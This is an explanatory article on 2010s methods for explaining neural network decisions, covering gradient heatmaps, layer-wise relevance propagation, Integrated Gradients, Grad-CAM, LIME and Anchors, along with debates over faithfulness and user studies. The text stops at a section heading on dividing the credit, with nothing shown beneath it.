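# Explaining neural network decisions in the 2010s: what the methods showed and why users found it hard to act on

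## What was an explanation of a neural network meant to provide?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs, film reviews into favourable and hostile, or loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay. During the 2010s, networks became the most accurate tool for many such tasks, but they produced classifications without giving reasons. The field that tries to supply those reasons is called explainable AI, or interpretability.

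### From pixels to a score

An image classifier receives a photograph as a long list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b, and usually replaces a negative total with zero, which gives the output max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces one number per category, called the class score, and a final formula turns the scores into probabilities, so the user sees something like "cat, 0.93". A text classifier works in much the same way after first replacing each word with a list of numbers.

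Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs the network on labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. AlexNet, the image classifier whose win in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the boom in deep networks, had about 60 million weights. Anyone with the file can read them but will learn almost nothing, because whether a weight of, say, −0.013 matters for a given photograph depends on what the earlier units put out and what the later ones do with the result. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offered a strict test of transparency, which was whether a person could take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. At one multiplication a second, a person using each of AlexNet's weights just once would need almost two years, and would still not know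 what in the picture led the network to label it a cat.

The gradient is easy to compute, though, and much of the field relies on it. It lists, for each input number, the rate at which the cat score changes when that number alone is raised by a tiny amount. If raising one pixel's brightness by 0.01 lifts the score from 8.000 to 8.002, the rate for that pixel is 0.2. Software can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The rates describe only tiny changes, so a rate of 0.2 may not predict what happens to the score if someone paints the pixel black.

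### One decision or the whole model

People who ask for an explanation may want different things. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguished global explanations, which describe the patterns a model uses in general (such as the key features governing galaxy formation), from local ones, which give the reasons for one decision (such as the rejection of a particular loan).

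Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a classifier to distinguish the species *Iris versicolor* from two other irises. Petal size matters most overall, but it counts in opposite directions for different flowers. An *Iris setosa* is ruled out because its petals are smaller than a *versicolor*'s, and an *Iris virginica* because its petals are larger. Averaging over all the flowers can cancel out these effects. Baehrens and colleagues therefore proposed explaining each case by the gradient of the predicted probability at that case. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. Where a classifier had no usable gradient, as with the irises, they fitted a smoother model to imitate it and explained that model instead.

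This is a post-hoc explanation, produced after training for a model that wasn't built to be readable. The alternative is to use a model that a person can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features. Lipton doubted that the two kinds of model are so clearly separated. A weighted sum over thousands of features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to understand than a compact network. Even a single weight can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes the patient's age. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, went further and treated "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other.

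### Explanations before deep learning

People wanted programs to explain their reasoning long before deep networks. MYCIN, a program written at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, used several hundred hand-written if-then rules. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program then printed the rule it was trying to apply, marking which conditions it had already established and what it would conclude if the remaining one held. The feature began as a debugging aid, but explanations mattered to doctors too. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by the MYCIN team, reports that a survey of 200 physicians ranked good explanations first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation program.

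MYCIN's explanations were almost guaranteed to be accurate because they showed the rules the program was using, but they still disappointed users. The program had no information about why a rule was medically sound, which made the rules hard for students to understand. A simple question could also mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew.

Neural networks had no explicit rules to show users, so in the 1990s researchers tried to extract some. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) that networks might not realise their full potential unless their decisions could be explained. The best-known method of the period is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It uses the network to label as many real and invented cases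 as needed, then builds a decision tree to reproduce those labels. On four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 86 to 96 per cent of test cases, with at most 15 branching points.

Those results are good, but the problems were small. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and the inputs had between 13 and 64 features, each with a name that meant something to a specialist. A small colour photograph has 150,000 pixel brightness values, which have no such meaning individually. Craven and Shavlik also did not test the trees on readers. They conceded that comprehensibility is hard to measure and counted the nodes and symbols in the tree instead.

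### Why demand rose after 2012

After AlexNet, the most accurate models were ones that nobody could interpret, and they were coming into use in medicine, credit and the courts. The largest organised response came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In slides for an industry day in August 2016, DARPA listed questions that users of machine learning could not get answered, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?".

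DARPA's programme began in May 2017 and ran for four years. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), state its goal as letting end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Because the trust must be appropriate, an explanation that makes people trust a faulty system more has failed. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, some built more structured models from the start, and some probed a finished model from outside. The planners assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They drew a graph of it but labelled the graph notional, and it plotted no measurements.

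Gunning and Aha insisted that only experiments with people could establish whether an explanation worked, and the programme ran them on a large scale. In July 2021 its manager, Matt Turek, reported user studies with about 12,700 participants, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, for instance through online crowd work. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough, and the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could itself hurt performance. Explanations helped more when the system was wrong. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust well above the level that explanations achieved alone.

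This is a more modest outcome than the one promised in the 2016 slides. Turek's list includes no effect sizes, and a preference for explanations is weak evidence that they are useful. In one of his examples, radiologists who saw sample cases chosen to explain a system for detecting collapsed lungs could predict the system's answer better than they could predict the condition. They had learned something about the system, which is different from getting better at diagnosis.

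### Who wanted explanations, and what they hoped to do

DARPA wanted explanations to help people who make decisions with a model's advice. An intelligence analyst must choose which of the items flagged by a model to report, and a military operator must choose which missions to hand to an autonomous vehicle. Doctors and judges who see a risk score are in the same position. An explanation has to help them judge, case by case and often quickly, whether the advice is right or should be overruled.

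Developers want explanations that help them find and fix faults. Lipton retells the well-known case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. These patients had died less often in the records because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. The model's accuracy on past records did not reveal this problem, but a developer who could see what the model had learned about asthma could have corrected it.

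People affected by a decision, such as an applicant whom a bank turns down or a defendant scored as likely to reoffend, want to contest it or to get a better one next time. Lipton, writing when new European rules seemed to promise a right to explanation, argued that an explanation helps them only if its claims are falsifiable and there is a way to change the decision if they prove false. He found almost nothing on this in the technical literature. Five years later, Turek's chart of user types included developers, end users and regulators but still left out the people affected by the decision.

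### Faithful, comprehensible, plausible

Suppose a bank's neural network rejects a loan applicant mainly because of her postcode. An explanation that cites her debts would be easy to read and would satisfy most loan officers, but it would misstate why the network rejected her. A full printout of the network's arithmetic would be correct but unreadable. A sentence that cites the postcode would be correct and readable, though a loan officer might find it odd.

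The printout and the sentence about the postcode are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what drove the output. The note about debts and the sentence about the postcode are comprehensible, meaning that the intended reader can understand them. The note is also plausible, meaning that it looks convincing to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the explanation is faithful and whether the model was right.

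Jacovi and Goldberg thought it was dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation. They also argued that nobody can check faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, since people who already knew how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation. Baehrens and colleagues applied their gradients to a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations, and the features that stood out matched what chemists already knew about toxic groups. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this encouraging result is evidence that the explanations were plausible, but it does not establish that the model used those groups.

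An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show what the model had relied on. The case is extreme, but it shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg add that no simplified account of a complex model can be faithful everywhere, so researchers should ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. Researchers still use the distinction between usefulness and faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the definitions and the idea that faithfulness is a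 matter of degree.

### What the word covered, and how to test it

Lipton's main complaint was that researchers called their methods interpretable without defining the word. When he sorted through their motives, he found several. Some wanted trust. If trust means confidence that the model is accurate, a test of accuracy can provide it without an explanation; if it means knowing *which* cases the model gets wrong, that is a different demand. Others hoped for clues about causes in the world, which a model that learns associations cannot guarantee. Some worried about what would happen when conditions changed, as with the asthma patients. Still others wanted useful information for a human decision-maker, or assurance that a decision was fair. A method might serve one of these aims and none of the others. In his account, people with any of these aims ask for an explanation because a model's score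 on test data leaves out something they care about.

Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out that many systems need no explanation. A machine that sorts letters by postal code, for example, has a long record, and its errors do little harm. Explanation becomes necessary when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system, for instance because they cannot list every way a car might fail. Researchers had been judging explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it.

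At the most demanding level, experts use the explanation on the real task. For example, doctors should make diagnoses with an explanation meant to help them diagnose, and the researcher should compare the outcome with how well explanations written by people help on the same task. Such trials are slow and expensive, so the middle level gives lay people a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations. They might do forward simulation, in which they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Or they might see the output as well and work out what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

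The least demanding level of evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a stand-in for the explanation's quality, such as the size of a tree or the number of features in a formula, and tries to improve it. Craven and Shavlik's count of nodes and symbols is one such measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such measures mainly where earlier experiments with people had shown that the stand-in tracks quality, and they listed the choice of stand-in as an open problem. To solve it, they imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people did at that task with that method, and filling it would take an experiment in a real application.

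## How did gradient methods turn a prediction into a heatmap?

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input for its contribution to the output. For images, software draws the scores over the picture as a heatmap. The gradient takes the least computation of any source of scores, and between 2013 and 2017 researchers built several methods on it, most of them to fix a fault in an earlier one. The heatmaps often look alike, but a bright pixel means something different in each method.

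### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model. If the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. Very close to a given photograph I₀, a deep network behaves almost like such a model, with the gradient ∂S/∂I at I₀ as its weights w. A colour pixel has three entries in the gradient, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues plotted the largest absolute value of the three.

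A pixel is bright on this map if the class score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel's brightness in the image. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where programs had to draw a box around each object. Their network had learned only from labels such as "dog", with no information about where the dog was. It failed on 46.4 per cent of the test images, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had more detailed training data. The gradient therefore carries information about location, but the map often picked out only the most distinctive part of an object, and a separate program used colour to find the rest.

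The map drops the gradient's sign, so a user can't tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. One reason to drop it, given by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) in *SmoothGrad*, is that a white ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a white one give gradients of opposite sign, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. Like any gradient, the map also shows only the effect of tiny changes to the pixels.

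### Discarding the negative signals

Raw gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. A second line of work produced much cleaner pictures by using the structure of convolutional networks, the usual design for images. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in its input. The results form a grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In some networks, max pooling layers then shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

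Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a method called DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit deep inside a convolutional network. DeconvNet sets every other unit in the layer to zero and runs the network in reverse. At each layer, it puts values back where max pooling had found them, replaces negative values with zero, and applies the filters in flipped form. The resulting image resembles a fragment of the original photograph. In one case, the image patches that most strongly activated a feature map seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass in the background.

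Simonyan and colleagues noticed that DeconvNet is almost the same calculation as the gradient. The two differ only at the step max(0, z), which researchers call a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The gradient passes a signal back through a ReLU if the unit was active on the way forward. DeconvNet passes it back if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both and called the result Guided Backpropagation. Four invented cases show the difference:

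| Input to the ReLU going forward | Signal arriving from above going back | Gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided Backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation discard negative signals, which come from units whose activity lowers the output. This leaves only the positive influences and makes the pictures sharp. But Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither method computes a true gradient. The resulting values are not rates of change, and they don't add up to the score either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that neither method can show evidence against a class.

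In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues computed a Guided Backpropagation map for each animal in a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the two maps were nearly identical. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) explains that Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet essentially recover part of the input image, which is unrelated to the network's decision. Much of the sharp detail that made these heatmaps plausible, such as the outlines of eyes and fur, therefore came from the photograph.

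### Sharing out the score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP assigns each pixel a share of the score, whereas the gradient shows how the score would change if that pixel changed. A positive share is evidence for the class, and a negative share is evidence against it.

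The calculation begins at the output, whose "relevance" is the score itself. Each unit j then divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. If input i contributed zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to a total of zⱼ, which includes the unit's constant bⱼ, it receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

The procedure repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Ideally, the total relevance stays the same at every layer, a property Bach and colleagues call conservation, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output.

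Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8, and its total of 4 is the sum of 5 from one input, −2 from another and 1 from the constant. The first input gets 5/4 × 8 = 10 and the second gets −2/4 × 8 = −4, which add up to 6. The remaining 2 goes to the constant, so relevance is only approximately conserved unless the user redistributes that 2 among the inputs.

The rule also gives extreme values when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5.00 and −4.99, the total is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 splits into 500 and −499. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the total. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4, but they now add up to only about 0.09, so the other 91 per cent of the relevance is not passed on to the inputs.

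An LRP score is a share of the output under a particular rule for dividing it. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and showed that conservation alone guarantees very little. One of their examples conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against it.

### Gradient times input

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a simpler way to calculate each pixel's share of the score, by multiplying the pixel's value by its entry in the gradient. The product estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel were zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the pixel's value changes to zero.

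*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an example to show why multiplying the gradient by the input matters. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so someone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second investment. But if the person has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000, which reverses the ranking. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a user who mistakes one for the other will draw the wrong conclusion.

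Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values has side effects. If black has the value 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Smilkov and colleagues, who give this example, also warn that some of the sharpness in these maps may come from the image itself, because an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

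### When the gradient is zero

The assumption of a constant gradient fails badly when a network already has all the evidence it needs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. The epsilon rule also gives 0, since the ReLU is inactive and the constant 1 receives all the relevance. All three methods assign x a score of 0, although x is the only input and setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

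This problem, called saturation, also occurs in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise artificial DNA sequences that contained both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. DeepLIFT also runs the network on a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. It then passes back the difference between each unit's activations on the two inputs. This difference can be large even where the gradient is zero.

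Sundararajan and colleagues kept the true gradient but computed it at many points. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ (for images, usually black) to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. That equals f(2) − f(0), the whole change in the output.

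Software replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0), the gradient is 1 at two of them, which gives 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. The user knows the answer should be 1 and can therefore tell that five points are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

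They argued for the method from axioms because they could find no convincing experimental test. If a heatmap looks wrong, the fault may lie in the method or in the network, and tests that delete pixels create unnatural images on which the network may behave oddly. They relied on these requirements:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. A feature that the output does not depend on must get zero.
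- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions must add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- Symmetry: two interchangeable inputs with equal values, and equal baseline values, must get equal scores.

DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance because it can give different scores to networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two such networks, max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)). For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's scores come to 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second, only because the constant is subtracted at a different step. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

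Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that two later papers found counterexamples to the original claim that these axioms uniquely identify Integrated Gradients. They provide four sets of axioms that do so within a class of methods. This makes the mathematics sound, but it can't show that the axioms are the right ones for a person trying to understand a decision.

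Completeness lets each score be read as a share of the output. In one molecule that a network had classified as active against a disease target, Sundararajan and colleagues attributed 46 per cent of the score to pairs of bonded atoms and −3 per cent to all other pairs. But these shares can still mislead when features work together. One example is a function that returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, although the output would be 0 if x₂ were 0. Another method, borrowed from economics, gives each a half, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two results is "somewhat subjective". The scores also depend on the baseline. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the later DeepLIFT paper, states that Integrated Gradients solves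 saturation but can still give highly misleading results.

### Different formulas, same heatmap

By 2017 users could choose among several methods with different justifications, but their heatmaps were often surprisingly similar. Ancona and colleagues explained why by rewriting the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT as modified gradient calculations that differ from the true gradient only in the factor applied at each non-linear step of the backward pass. The true gradient uses the slope of the step, the epsilon rule uses the step's output divided by its input, and DeepLIFT uses the change in output from the baseline divided by the change in input.

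For a ReLU, the slope equals the ratio of output to input. If the input is 3, the output is 3, and the slope and ratio are both 1. If the input is −2, the output is 0, and the slope and ratio are both 0. So in a network whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs, the epsilon rule gives exactly gradient times input, provided that the totals include the constants and ε is negligibly small. Shrikumar and colleagues had already derived this result in 2016.

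If the network also has no constants, DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero gives the same scores, and so does Integrated Gradients when it explains the class score. Scaling the whole input up from zero never switches a ReLU on or off in such a network, so the gradient is the same at every point along the path. The methods can disagree about the saturating function f because it has two constants, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give 1 for this function, while the others give 0. LRP with the epsilon rule does not avoid flat regions in a ReLU network, although Sundararajan and colleagues listed LRP among the methods that do.

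Outside these conditions, the methods give different results. Sigmoid units output 0.5 for an input of 0, so the ratio in the epsilon rule can become extremely large, and Ancona and colleagues found the rule's maps meaningless for networks with these units. DeepLIFT's results were close to those of Integrated Gradients in most of their experiments, but not in a recurrent text network whose units multiply their inputs together.

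Two matching heatmaps may therefore be weak evidence. If LRP and gradient times input agree about a ReLU network, they are probably the same calculation under two names. Ancona and colleagues also proved a limit on all of these methods. Adding up the scores of a group of features correctly predicts the effect of removing them, for groups of every size, only if the model behaves linearly, because one score per feature can't represent interactions between features.

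### Averaging away the noise

None of this explained the scattered dots in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph and altered it so slightly that a person could not see any change. The network still classified it correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply. They suspected that much of the noise consisted of meaningless local wiggles in the class score. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps:

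M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise).

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best, and going above 50 copies made little visible difference. The procedure also works with other gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients.

A SmoothGrad score is the average sensitivity to a pixel over many noisy copies of the image. Because it still measures sensitivity, it does not solve the saturation problem. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 around x = 2 almost never reaches the sloping part of the curve, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

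It is less clear whether the smoother map is also more faithful. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, on about 200 images, and admitted that the network might really rely on the scattered pixels. They also found that presentation has a large effect. A few pixels have such extreme gradients that the rest of the heatmap can be almost entirely black unless the software caps those gradients. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise to SmoothGrad itself, which creates copies of the image with pixel values outside the valid range.

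### Finding the region

Class activation mapping gives up on single pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took advantage of the fact that the last convolutional layer still has a spatial layout, and that its feature maps respond to fairly complex patterns, such as parts of objects. They removed the layers after it and connected the feature maps almost directly to the output. The network adds up each feature map fₖ over all positions, multiplies the sum by a weight wₖ for the class, and adds the results. Changing the order of the additions gives a score for each position:

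M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y).

These scores add up exactly to the class score, so each is a true share of the output. But the method only works on networks with this structure, so Zhou and colleagues had to retrain theirs, and accuracy fell by one or two percentage points in most cases.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed that restriction with Grad-CAM. It gets the weight of each feature map from the gradient, by averaging the rate at which the class score changes with the map's values over all Z positions:

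αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).

Grad-CAM then computes max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ) at each position, where αₖ is the weight of feature map Aₖ. Suppose there are two feature maps, one for stripes with a weight of 0.5 and one for a dog's muzzle with a weight of −0.2. A position with values of 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position with values of 0 and 5 scores −1, which becomes 0 because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to keep only evidence for the chosen class.

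This solved the problem of the cat and the dog, because the map for each animal now covered only that animal. Grad-CAM also located objects better than the plain gradient on the same network, with an error of 56.5 per cent against 61.1 per cent when only the top guess counted. But its scores no longer add up to the output, and its maps are coarse. For the networks in the paper, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a block of about 16 by 16 pixels in a standard image. The smooth patches of colour that users see come from enlarging this grid.

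A Grad-CAM map shows roughly where in the image the evidence for a prediction lies, but not what that evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the map covers the cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" over other kinds of cat. They multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation to add this detail, and the result showed stripes, ears and eyes. However, there is evidence that Guided Backpropagation partly redraws the input, so the stripes may be visible because they are in the photograph, whether or not the network used them.

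Finer maps have the same limitation. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. The map can't show whether the network responds to the boundary's colour, contrast or shape, which a doctor would need to know to check the diagnosis.

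These methods remained in use after the 2010s. Wang and colleagues' 2024 survey still builds its classification around the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and noise-averaging methods such as SmoothGrad, and attributes their appeal to the fact that they work on a trained network without changing it. Plain gradients help to find the smallest change that will fool a network. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT divide a score among features, while Grad-CAM gives a quick check on whether a classifier is responding to the object or to its surroundings.

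## How was a model explained by changing its inputs?

One way to explain a model's decision is to remove part of the input, run the model again and see how much the score changes. This needs only the model's outputs, while gradient methods need access to a network's weights. It works on any model, including those without a usable gradient, such as large collections of decision trees. But it can take thousands of runs, and the user has to decide what to put in place of the missing part.

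### Covering part of the picture

The simplest of these methods is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability their network gave the correct class at each position, to see whether it was recognising the object or just its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

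An occlusion score is the measured change in the output when part of the input is covered, so unlike a gradient, it doesn't rely on the effect of tiny changes. It can also correct an impression formed by looking at the network's internal activations. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

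Occlusion can miss regions that matter because it covers only one at a time. If either headlight is enough for a network to recognise a car, covering one changes nothing, so both score zero.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removed many parts at once, in random combinations. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a surrogate model that imitates the original one near a single input. It has four steps:

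1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make several thousand copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed, and run the model on every copy. For images, LIME paints the removed superpixels grey.
3. Give each copy z a weight that depends on its distance D from the original x. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where a larger σ lets more distant copies count.
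4. Fit a weighted sum of the parts that predicts the model's outputs on the copies, with errors on close copies counting most.

The surrogate is the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the original model, and z′ marks each part of the copy as 1 (present) or 0 (removed). L measures how poorly the surrogate matches the model near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for surrogates with at most K parts and to infinity for all others. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits the weights.

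"Why Should I Trust You?" applied LIME to Google's Inception network, whose top answer for a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar". The superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) that LIME weighted in favour of that answer included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable. LIME can also expose a bad reason for a prediction, as when a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. Explaining each Inception prediction took about ten minutes, while explaining one from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

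Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so the right answer was known. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect. But this was an easy test for LIME, because its surrogate could include as many words as the classifiers used. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is very non-linear even close to the input. The choice of parts can also hide the reason for a decision. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, a list of superpixels cannot show that the colour was responsible.

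### Rules that keep the prediction the same

A reader can't tell from a LIME explanation which other inputs it applies to. For the review "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, but in "not good" the same word gets a negative weight. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the weights with an if-then rule. In this example, the rule is that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always classify it as positive.

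Formally, a rule A is an anchor for an input x if x satisfies A and

P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ τ.

Here z is a random variation of x, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95. For text, they kept the words in the rule and replaced the others with random words of the same grammatical type, favouring words similar to the originals. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates. Among the rules that pass the threshold, it returns the one with the greatest coverage, the share of variations to which the rule applies. The software estimates the probability from samples, so there is a small chance that the true probability for an accepted rule is below 0.95.

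An anchor can show how little of an input affects the answer. For a system that answers questions about photographs, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

A drawback of anchors is that many cover very few cases. The average anchor applied to 1.1 per cent of test cases for a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, compared with 28.6 per cent for a simpler model of loan repayment. Coverage is lowest near a decision boundary, where almost any change alters the prediction. For example, the anchor for a man with a predicted 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000 needed nine conditions.

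The 95 per cent also applies to the artificial variations, so it may not hold for real inputs. To vary a photograph of a beagle, the software kept a few patches of the dog and covered the rest with other pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues called the results "quite unrealistic".

### Dividing the credit

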